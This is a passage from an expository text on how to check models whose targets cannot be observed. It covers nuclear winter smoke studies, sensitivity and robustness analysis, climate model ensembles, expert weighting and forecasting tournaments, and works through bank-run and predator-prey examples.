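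Researchers also don't know how such a fire would start and spread. The flash from a nuclear explosion can set fire to things kilometres away, but the blast wave that follows can put out some of the flames. It can also knock down buildings and leave smouldering rubble that later grows into a larger fire. The National Academies found that scientists do not understand well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. In the only two observed cases, the fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the one at Hiroshima, perhaps because of hills, firebreaks and a lack of fuel.

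These differences could determine whether a war causes a nuclear winter. In one set of simulations discussed by a National Academies committee, fires whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 km had a negligible effect on the climate. The committee identified the amount of smoke reaching the stratosphere as one of the main reasons studies of the same war disagree.

The composition and coating of the soot are also uncertain. Some simulations of nuclear war have treated all the smoke in the stratosphere as black carbon, which would rise extremely fast, but the committee said that the proportion of black carbon isn't well established. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Towering Wildfire Clouds Are Affecting the Stratosphere, and the Climate* reports that aircraft measurements of wildfire smoke found black carbon particles with a very thick coating, apparently of organic material. Coatings affect how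 easily particles take up water, and so how much of the soot rain removes as it rises. If soot from a burning city had a different coating, a different share of it might reach the stratosphere.

The National Academies committee rated climate simulation as relatively robust but found that fires, weapons use and people's reactions were much less well understood. It also found that researchers had not tested their models comprehensively enough, and asked for organised comparisons between models. Scientists had confirmed one link in the chain leading to nuclear winter and improved another, but someone who heard only about the Canadian smoke could easily think they had confirmed the whole chain.

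### When a result carries over

Before applying a result to an unobserved target, a modeller should ask whether the same mechanism would operate there. Black carbon absorbs sunlight whether it comes from trees or furniture, so the self-lifting seen in wildfire smoke should also occur in smoke from a burning city. Findings about how wildfires spread are much harder to apply, because wildfires move through standing trees and grass, whereas a city after a nuclear explosion would contain flattened buildings, broken gas pipes and many simultaneous fires.

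Even when the mechanism is the same, the target can be far outside the range of scales that anyone has measured. The Canadian smoke contained about 6,000 tonnes of black carbon. Yu and colleagues cite a typical estimate of about 50,000 tonnes for each weapon used on a city, so a hundred such weapons would produce five million tonnes, more than 800 times as much. Models predict that this smoke would rise to 50 km or more, whereas the Australian smoke reached 30 km. The effects also may not grow in proportion to the amount of smoke, because adding more makes little difference once smoke blocks most of the sunlight.

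Rasmussen's team took this problem seriously for reactors. They warned readers not to multiply the risk of one reactor by 1,000 to get a figure for the year 2000, because the reactors built by then would differ from the ones they had studied. (They expected the newer ones to be safer.)

The hardest thing to check is whether the parts will behave differently together than they do alone. Two pumps may fail from a shared cause, or a pump that passes every test in a clean, dry room may stop when a broken pipe fills the room with steam. Suppose the bank's staff study how customers reacted when one small bank failed, and find that most moved their savings to a larger bank. If ten banks fail in a week, the same fear may lead people to withdraw cash instead, because no bank looks safe.

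Studying systems that are closer to the target can reveal interactions that people hadn't thought to test for. When scientists studied the Australian fires, they were surprised to find evidence that reactions on smoke particles can turn chlorine in the stratosphere into forms that destroy ozone. Existing studies of nuclear war had left these reactions out, so they may have underestimated how much ozone a war would destroy.

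The next large wildfire will also allow a stricter test of the part the models already seem to get right. Modellers could fix the fraction of black carbon and the reaction rate in advance, predict how high the smoke will rise and how long it will last, and then compare their predictions with satellite observations. To learn more about burning cities, researchers would have to measure the soot from fires in built-up areas, as the National Academies committee recommends.

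## Varying the assumptions and comparing models

Even after testing every part she can, a modeller still relies on some unchecked assumptions. She can change them and see whether her results change, all without observing the target. If a result holds, she can worry less about the assumptions she changed. People disagree about whether she also has more reason to believe the result.

### Sensitivity analysis

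Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Ecologists did this with BEFORE, a computer model of the beech forest that once covered much of central Europe. In the model, the forest takes about a century to lose all trace of an extreme storm, so checking this in a real forest would take about as long. Weisberg reports in *Validating Idealized Models* that the ecologists varied 14 of the model's 16 parameters, each within a plausible range around an observed value.

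The simplest method is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their usual values, but this can miss inputs that matter in combination. Suppose the central bank's staff want to know what share of a bank's deposits could leave in a day. They multiply the share of depositors who panic by the share of her savings that each can withdraw:

| | Limit of 10% | Limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody panics** | 0% | 0% |
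| **60% panic** | 6% | 30% |

If they start from the top left and raise only the limit, nothing happens, because nobody is withdrawing money. If they raise only the panic, 6% of deposits leave. They would conclude that the limit doesn't matter, although the bank loses 30% of its deposits when both are raised. The problem gets worse with more inputs. Ten inputs with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and someone who changes one input at a time from a single starting point tests only 11 of them.

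A better method lets all the inputs vary together and asks how much of the variation in the output comes from each. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the usual index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The variance, $\mathrm{Var}$, measures how spread out a quantity is. To calculate the numerator, the modeller fixes $X_i$ at one value and averages the output over all the values of the other inputs. She repeats this for every value of $X_i$ and takes the variance of the averages. She then divides by the variance of the output when all the inputs vary.

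Take the model $Y = X_1 + 3X_2$, where the two inputs are independent and each has variance $v$. Multiplying a quantity by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = v + 9v = 10v$$

$$S_1 = \frac{v}{10v} = 0.1 \qquad\qquad S_2 = \frac{9v}{10v} = 0.9$$

If the modeller has money to measure only one input, she should measure $X_2$, because knowing it would remove 90% of the variance.

These two indices add up to 1 because each input has the same effect whatever the other one is. For the bank, each input's effect depends on the other. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the average outflow is 0% without panic and 18% with it, and 3% with the low limit and 15% with the high one. The index is about 0.53 for panic and just under a quarter for the limit. The remaining variance, also just under a quarter, comes from the two acting together. So the limit matters a good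 deal, although changing one input at a time didn't show it.

The indices depend on the ranges that the modeller chooses. If $X_1$ is really three times as spread out as she thought, its variance is nine times as large, and both indices become 0.5. The indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk make the same assumption, even though an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is likely to be good at others. They still recommend sensitivity analysis for these models, because an error in an input matters less if large changes to it barely affect the result. But they accept that a model can pass this check and still misrepresent the world. The bank model has no input for emergency lending, so no index can show how much emergency lending matters.

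### Replacing the assumptions

Robustness analysis goes further and checks whether a result survives when the modeller replaces the model's assumptions with different ones. For instance, she might change the shape of a growth curve as well as its rate, a choice that matters a lot in forecasts of advanced AI. (Exploratory modelling can include such changes too, but its users are often looking for the places where a conclusion breaks down.)

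In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins popularized the idea of checking a result by building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify different things. Every model of a population simplifies something, so a biologist can't easily tell from one model whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. If several models give a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

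Weisberg describes how to do this starting from a single model. The modeller finds a result, systematically changes the model's assumptions, especially the unrealistic ones, and checks after each change whether the result still holds. She can change parameter values, which is sensitivity analysis again, or add or remove causes. She can also change the kind of mathematics, for example by replacing equations in which time is continuous with ones in which it advances in steps.

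The Lotka–Volterra equations produce cycles that stay the same size, a well-known result that fails this test. The cycles shrink if the modeller adds any limit on how many prey the habitat can support, and their size also stops being constant if she makes time advance in steps. An ecologist who sees steady cycles in a real population therefore shouldn't be quick to treat them as evidence for the original equations.

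### The Volterra principle

Another result of the same equations, the Volterra principle, is much more robust to changes in the assumptions. It holds that, other things being equal, spraying a poison that kills both predators and prey will increase the prey population and reduce the predator population.

Averaged over a cycle, the equations give $d/c$ prey and $a/b$ predators, where $b$ and $c$ are the effects of their meetings. A poison that kills both species at rate $h$ lowers the growth rate of the prey from $a$ to $a-h$ and raises the death rate of the predators from $d$ to $d+h$. The averages become

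$$\text{prey} = \frac{d+h}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{predators} = \frac{a-h}{b}$$

With $a$ and $d$ at 1 and $b$ and $c$ at 0.1, there are on average 10 prey and 10 predators without the poison. If $h$ is 0.2, the averages are 12 prey and 8 predators. The prey increase because the predators must eat enough to replace those that die if their numbers are to hold steady, and when more of them die, this takes more prey.

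That reasoning doesn't depend on the cycles, so it should still hold after a change that removes them. If the habitat can support at most 50 prey, the populations stop cycling and settle at 10 prey and 8 predators without the poison, and at 12 prey and 5.6 predators with it, so the principle still holds.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* cites work by Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman that found the principle in predator–prey models with different simplifications. This is good evidence that the principle follows from what the models share, but it doesn't establish whether the predicted effect will occur in a particular farmer's field.

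### Is agreement evidence?

According to Weisberg, finding a result in one model supports only the conditional claim that, other things being equal, if a real system has the same structure as the model, the result will occur there. To remove the "if", modelers have to validate the model for that system. Robustness analysis reduces the need to say "other things being equal", because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the model's peculiarities. When the target is missing, modelers usually can't validate the model, so robustness analysis improves the claim but leaves it conditional.

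The best-known critics, Orzack and Sober (1993), objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that agreement among models is not in itself evidence about the world, because the modeller has only compared models with each other and has not observed any animals. They also pointed out that Levins's models couldn't be independent, because he required them to share an assumption. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true, but if all of them are false, they may agree because they share a mistake.

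Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that a robust theorem, which links a common structure to a result, can have some confirmation even without direct evidence. Lehtinen makes the related suggestion that robustness strengthens the indirect links between a result and existing evidence, but doesn't by itself make the result highly probable. For example, if biologists have independent evidence that predators depend on their prey for food, that evidence supports the Volterra principle once they show that the principle follows from this dependence.

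Schupbach replies that agreement is evidence when it rules out a rival explanation of the result. His main example comes from experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. He wondered whether the pollen's unusual shape was responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it jiggled too. The cause could still have been some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and they also jiggled. Each experiment was very similar to the one before, but it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Much later, Jean Perrin could argue from a long series of such experiments that the motion must come from movements inside the liquid.

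Schupbach thinks that models can work the same way. Someone may suspect that the Volterra principle appears only because the prey in the model can't hide. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to the principle being right, 30% to this suspicion, and 20% to some other explanation of the result. A modeller then lets the prey hide and gets the same result. If the suspicion predicted that the result would disappear, and the other two explanations predicted that it would stay, the chance that the principle is right rises to

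$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.2} \approx 0.71$$

If the suspicion had only a 3% chance to begin with, and other explanations had 47%, ruling it out would raise the probability of the model's conclusion from 50% to just under 52%. Even ten variations on an assumption nobody doubts add very little, so a modeller who wants to persuade people should vary the assumptions those people doubt.

### Three models or one

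The value of agreement between models also depends heavily on what they have in common. Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a model is three times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the model supports the claim, the odds that it is true rise from even to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

Now suppose we have three such models, all of which support the claim. If they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one model's result tells us nothing more about another's, we can multiply:

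$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27 \qquad\qquad \frac{27}{27+1} \approx 0.96$$

But the same assumption may decide the result in all three models. For example, three teams may have modeled the banking system and all left out emergency lending. Once one model predicts ten bank failures, we know the others will too, so their results leave the probability at 75%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose each model supports the claim 75% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false. They are independent except for a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all three support it whatever the truth. The chance that all three support it is then

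$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.480 \quad \text{if the claim is true}$$

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25^3 \approx 0.114 \quad \text{if it is false}$$

The odds are only about 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. A one-in-ten chance that the models share a flaw removes most of the evidence that the second and third models added. As with the reactor's two pumps, an analyst who examines the models one at a time may never notice a shared flaw.

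### When climate models agree

Climate scientists often run a group of models, called an ensemble, and pay attention when the members agree. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker asked whether such agreement shows that a prediction is likely to be true, justifies significantly more confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She set out conditions for each and concluded that the ensembles of the time didn't meet them. She limited this conclusion to the arguments she had considered, so another might still work.

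One way to meet the condition for likely truth is to show that at least one model in the ensemble is probably right about the prediction. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) gives the example of an investigator who knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder and that the others can only guess or lie. If everybody names the same suspect, the witness must have named him too, even though the investigator doesn't know who the witness is.

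Modelling centres just contribute the best climate models they have, so nobody can be sure that any of the models makes the right assumptions. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends robustness analysis for cases where the varied assumptions cover the possibilities in the right way, but claims that this happens only sometimes. Covering the possibilities is easiest when there are few of them, such as prey that can hide and prey that can't.

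Clouds are one source of the biases that climate models share. The models typically divide the world into grid squares 50 to 100 km across, which are too large to represent individual clouds. Each model therefore needs a rule to estimate the clouds' effect from conditions across each square. If all the rules err in the same direction, the models can agree closely and still be wrong.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks Schupbach's account can help here. Suppose a model gives more than 2°C of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. A critic says the model's rule for clouds is responsible, so the scientists replace it with another and still get more than 2°C. Winsberg counts this as ruling out a rival explanation of the result. Ryan O'Loughlin objects that real climate models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them seldom isolates one possible cause.

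Harris argues that Winsberg's example fails even when only the cloud rule changes. Something in the water made Brown's pollen move, but real-world warming doesn't cause a number to appear in a computer. To explain the models' agreement, we would have to suppose that the warming is real and that both models are good enough to detect it. If the two cloud rules conflict in a way that matters, at most one model can be right for good reasons, so this explanation fails. If the conflict doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and there was no rival explanation to rule out.

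Her objection seems right when scientists draw conclusions about the actual climate from the models. It is weaker against a narrower claim about the models themselves. If the scientists didn't know whether the cloud rule was producing the 2°C, they have learned that the result doesn't need that rule, and they can start looking at other possible causes.

*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, is more optimistic. In her example, climate models that are built differently all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, all include greenhouse gases as a cause, and have independent support for their other assumptions. She argues that this can increase our confidence in the shared cause. Her argument depends on evidence from outside the models, including a century of temperature records. Models of nuclear war can have support for some of their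 parts, but there is no record of past nuclear wars for them to reproduce.

Dethier attributes the problem to agreement itself and expects other ways of using climate models to be more informative. This is plausible, because reporting only that twenty models agree leaves out how much their results differed and how well each matched past observations.

### Averaging models

A modeller can use that information to give better models more influence. In Bayesian model averaging, she combines the predictions of several models and weights each model by its probability given the evidence. Weather forecasters can do this well because they can compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day.

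Suppose two models start with equal weights. One day model A gives an 80% chance of rain and model B gives 40%. It rains. A gave twice as much probability to what happened, so its weight becomes twice B's. (If it had stayed dry, B would have gained by 3 to 1, because it gave 60% to a dry day and A only 20%.) If A now gives a 60% chance of rain for the next day and B gives 30%, the combined forecast is

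$$\frac{2}{3} \times 0.6 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.5$$

After a few months, the weights reflect a long record, and a model that has forecast badly gets very little weight. Jackson and colleagues cite work showing that this method gives weather forecasters well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It also gives narrower ranges than the unweighted models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI risk modelers could combine models in a similar way.

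But the weather does most of the work in this method. Suppose one bank model gives a 2% chance per decade of a week with ten failures and another gives 10%. Two decades pass without such a week. Starting from equal weights, the odds in favour of the first model become

$$\frac{0.98^2}{0.90^2} \approx 1.19$$

Its weight has risen from 50% to 54%. After twenty years, the average still mostly reflects the weights the staff chose at the start.

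Giving every model equal weight makes the average depend on which models people happened to build. If one model gives 2% and another gives 10%, the average is 6%. If two other teams then build slightly different versions of the second model, the average of all four is about 8%, although nobody has learned anything new about banks. The staff could treat the three similar models as one, but then they would have to judge how similar models must be to be grouped together.

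When no outcomes are available, it is probably more useful to report the separate results and find out why they differ. Jackson and colleagues also point out that models can rank policies in the same order even when their estimates of the damage differ. The central bank's staff could use such a ranking, unless all the models leave out something that favours one policy.

### Sargent's advice for unobservable systems

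Simulation engineers face the same problem when a client wants a model of a factory or a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Sargent thinks people usually can't have high confidence in a model of a system they can't observe, because that would require comparing the model's output with the system's under several conditions. He advises them to explore the model's behaviour as thoroughly as possible and to compare it with other valid models where they can.

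In a 2016 tutorial by Sargent, Yaacoub and another colleague, exploring a model includes plotting its output so that its developers and subject experts can judge it without any data from the system. The bank's staff might plot the number of failures against the share of depositors who panic. If failures fall as panic rises, something is probably wrong. If they rise, a banker who has seen enough real withdrawals may still be able to say that they rise too steeply.

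Sargent lists comparison with other models as a standard technique, but those models must be valid. A modeller can compare a simple case of her simulation with a known mathematical result, or compare the whole simulation with another already tested against a real system. The staff can make the first comparison by shrinking their model to two banks and calculating the losses by hand. They can't make the second for the week with ten failures, because nobody has a tested model of such a week. If they use another team's untested model instead, a disagreement will show that at least one of the two is wrong, but an agreement may only mean that both teams relied on the same textbooks.

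## Testing methods and experts on questions with known answers

If the central bank's staff can't find out whether their model is right about the week with ten failures, they can check how often similar models have been right about other things. Suppose the consultant who estimated the cost of fusion by doubling the cost of nuclear power had used the same rule for 40 other new kinds of power station and come close for 35 of them. Investors would then have a good reason to take the fusion estimate seriously, even if nobody could explain why doubling works.

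A record like this partly answers Tan's reliability challenge, because it makes luck an unlikely explanation for a method's success. But most of the settled questions are about ordinary events over short periods, so we need further reason to think a method that answers them well will also work for a banking collapse.

### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate modellers have an unusually long record, because they have been publishing projections of global temperature since about 1970. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed. They looked only at the years after each projection came out, up to 2017 at the latest. Modellers often test a model on past temperatures too, but they may have adjusted it to fit those temperatures. (Hausfather and colleagues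 also examined a projection from 2007, but left it out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to say much.)

Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss because the model has the physics wrong or because its users gave it the wrong future emissions. Climate modellers have no special knowledge of how fast economies will grow, so Hausfather and colleagues separated the two kinds of error. They used forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. For each model, and for the real world, they calculated

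$$\text{warming per doubling of CO}_2 = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing caused by people, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the result is 1.85°C.

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. Five of the seven that had missed now passed, while one that had passed, a 1970 projection by Mitchell, now failed. Its temperatures had been about right because two errors cancelled out. Like several other models of the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made it respond too strongly. It also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low.

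The most famous miss was the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988, which overestimated the later warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing did. If warming is proportional to forcing, the physics accounts for an excess of only about

$$\frac{1.54}{1.27} - 1 \approx 21\%$$

Hausfather and colleagues found that the remaining difference was within the uncertainty of the measurements.

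Fourteen out of 17 is the better guide to conditional claims, such as how much the world will warm if emissions follow a certain path. Ten out of 17 is more relevant to predicting the actual temperature, because that prediction also depends on the emissions forecast.

The 17 projections behind both counts are not all independent, since three are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model and two more come from a 1981 model. But the models did much better than a forecast of no change, which was plausible in 1970, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. The record gives good support to newer projections of global temperature over a few decades, but much less to a projection of Mediterranean rainfall, which nobody tested here.

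### Using one model as reality

Scientists can test a method for predicting the climate of 2100 without waiting until then. They choose one climate model and treat its simulated world as the real one. Using that model's records only up to today, they apply the method to predict a range of temperatures for 2100, then check whether the range contains the temperature the model gives for that year. They repeat the test with each of the other models as the pretend world, each time excluding everything else about that model from the information the method uses.

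Suppose each of 20 models is treated in turn as the real world, and the method gives ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The method passes if its ranges contain the answer in about 18 of the 20 cases. If they contain it in only 11, the ranges are too narrow, and there is little reason to trust them in the real world, which is probably harder to predict than a simplified copy of it.

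The bank's staff could similarly simulate a banking system for 10,000 years and count the weeks in which ten banks fail. Then they could give an analyst 20 years of the simulated accounts and ask her how often such weeks happen. If her estimate is far off even in a simulation with simple rules, the staff shouldn't rely on her method for real banks.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test can't reveal a mistake that all 20 models share, such as one in their rules for clouds.

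### Scoring experts

When no model has a track record, people often have to rely on experts. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed a way to score experts and give more weight to those who score higher. Analysts have since used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the classical model works. Each expert answers the questions that the analysts care about, plus roughly ten calibration questions from her own field. She does not know the true answers to the calibration questions when she responds, but the analysts will learn them. For each quantity, she usually gives three figures, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

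Suppose the bank's staff ask a regulator and a trader ten calibration questions each about deposits and loans. The table shows where the true values fell.

| Position of the true value | Expected | Regulator | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the first figure | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Between the first and second | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Between the second and third | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the third figure | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

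Only one answer in ten should fall outside an expert's outer figures. That is what happened to the regulator, but half of the answers fell outside the trader's. To measure how far each expert is from the expected pattern, the staff calculate

$$D = 2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of true values that fell in row $i$, and $p_i$ is the share that should have. An empty row adds nothing to $D$, which is about 1.5 for the regulator and 10.6 for the trader. The staff then use the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often an expert whose probabilities were right would get a $D$ at least this large by chance. The result is the calibration score, which Colson and Cooke call statistical accuracy. It is about 0.68 for the regulator and 0.014 for the trader.

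An expert can get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so there is a second score for informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Suppose it is 0.5 for the regulator and 1.5 for the trader. The staff multiply each expert's two scores:

$$0.68 \times 0.5 = 0.34 \qquad\qquad 0.014 \times 1.5 = 0.021$$

The regulator gets about 94% of the weight and the trader about 6%. The trader's ranges are three times as informative, but this makes little difference because calibration scores vary much more than informativeness scores. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it. A minimum of 0.05 would exclude the trader.

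The staff can now apply the weights to a question without a known answer. They want to know whether a bank would lose more than a quarter of its deposits on the day after the country's largest bank fails. The regulator gives this a 30% chance and the trader 99%. The weighted answer is

$$0.94 \times 0.30 + 0.06 \times 0.99 \approx 0.34$$

With equal weights it would be about 0.65.

When combining experts' forecasts, it's important to average their probabilities and not their figures. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely, whereas averaging their probabilities gives weight to both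 of the original ranges.

### Do the weights help?

The ideal test would use the true answers to the questions the analysts cared about, but those answers are rarely available. Researchers therefore set aside some of the calibration questions, calculate the experts' weights from the rest, and check how well the weighted answers match the known answers to the questions they set aside.

Early tests gave conflicting results. In the first, Robert Clemen hid one question at a time and found that giving experts unequal weights worked better than weighting them equally in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage for unequal weights in one analysis but not in another.

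Cooke objects that hiding one question at a time is unfair to the weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Both experts did equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now hide one of the tails. The remaining tosses include more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails falls to

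$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

and the combination does badly on the hidden tail. Hiding a head causes the same problem in reverse.

Colson and Cooke instead hid a fifth of the questions at a time, in every possible combination. The weighted experts had better combined scores in 26 of 33 studies. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had 49 studies, and the weighted experts did better in 42.

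The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, the weighted experts were much more informative than equal weights but slightly worse calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. A user who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether some experts had been lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of real experts' answers. If skill didn't matter, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the real experts differed far more than luck could explain. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 earlier studies were statistically accurate, so a panel chosen by reputation will probably include some people like the trader.

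Cooke helped to write all these reviews of his own method, although the data are public and anyone can check them. A larger problem is that the hidden questions came from the same lists as the questions that set the weights. The tests therefore show only that an expert who does well on some questions about a subject, such as food poisoning, tends to do well on others about the same subject. If the bank's staff ask about deposits in ordinary months, they may find the person who knows most about those months, who may not be the best judge of the scenario.

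### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Organisers of forecasting contests also need true answers. They often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a score of

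$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and is graded by the Brier score, where lower is better. She expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 90% to sound more confident. She therefore does best by being honest, but only if somebody eventually finds out what happened.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to score forecasts when the outcome cannot be observed. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to look hard for the truth, her best guess about their answer is her own best guess about the truth.

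The forecasters could also skip the research and all give the same easy answer. For example, they could all say that pandemics will kill zero people in the next century and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't work if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does careful research and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The others then have to do the research too.

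One way to score forecasts on questions that can't be resolved is to reward people for matching a panel of superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. An experiment in June 2021 tested this method on questions that did get answers. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the panel, and a third knew that nobody would score them. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on the outcomes.

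*Reciprocal Scoring* also describes a second study, in which two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates converged, but the scoring rewards convergence, so this isn't much evidence that they were right. Karger and colleagues also compared the resulting ranking of policies with later research and judged that it held up, which matters more.

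The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that people in the first study were predicting a separate panel with a proven record, not each other. This gave them a stronger reason to be honest, so the study provides less support for contests in which two similar groups predict each other.

Karger and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent and are not all in the same direction. If both groups learned from the same textbook, and it led them to expect two bank failures when the right answer is ten, everyone would answer two and get a perfect score.

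The prize can even discourage a forecaster who notices the mistake. In their model, she loses $\alpha(f-\theta)^2$ if her forecast $f$ misses the truth $\theta$, because she cares about being right, and $\pi(f-\bar f)^2$ if it differs from the average forecast $\bar f$, because she wants the prize. Her best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha\theta + \pi\bar f}{\alpha + \pi}$$

If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she says $(10 + 3 \times 2)/4 = 4$. A larger prize would move her answer closer to 2.

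### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions concerned the next few years and others the period up to 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who were more accurate on the short-term questions tended to hold particular views on the long-term ones.

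Participants also predicted each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this well gave much lower estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the risk at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

The people with low estimates may have understood their opponents' arguments better. Another possible explanation is that people with unusual opinions may predict others' views badly simply because they overestimate how much others agree with them. If most participants thought extinction very unlikely, this bias would produce the same pattern whichever side was right.

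The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The typical individual, though, did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat the rule that trends would continue. Many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, which gave simple rules an advantage.

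Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off, so the results don't justify trusting experts more about the future of technology. The experts expected equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, but the results are what we would expect if experts simply tend to predict faster progress in their own fields.

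### Does accuracy carry over?

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. So these results don't show that better forecasters are more or less worried about extinction.

This result doesn't show that skill on short-run questions is useless for long-run ones. To test that, the institute would need to know who was right about 2100. We would see this result if the skill were useless, but we might also see it if the skill helps a little and 38 questions are too few to identify the people who have it. Several of the questions were also related, since AI systems that improve at one test usually improve at others, so a participant who was wrong about AI in general would have lost points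 on all of them.

We have better evidence that accuracy carries over between similar questions than between dissimilar ones. Cooke's experts kept their relative skill from one question to another in the same field, and Hausfather's climate models use physics that will still apply in 2050. The tournament's forecasters had to go from questions about the next three years to one about the next 78, and from frequent events to one that has never happened. Forecasters of advanced AI have even less of a record to use, since Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes for checking calibration.

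More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute plans to check whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions also do well on these. If they do, their accuracy on forecasts about three years ahead will have carried over to forecasts about eight years ahead.

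## Updating a model while its target stays unobserved

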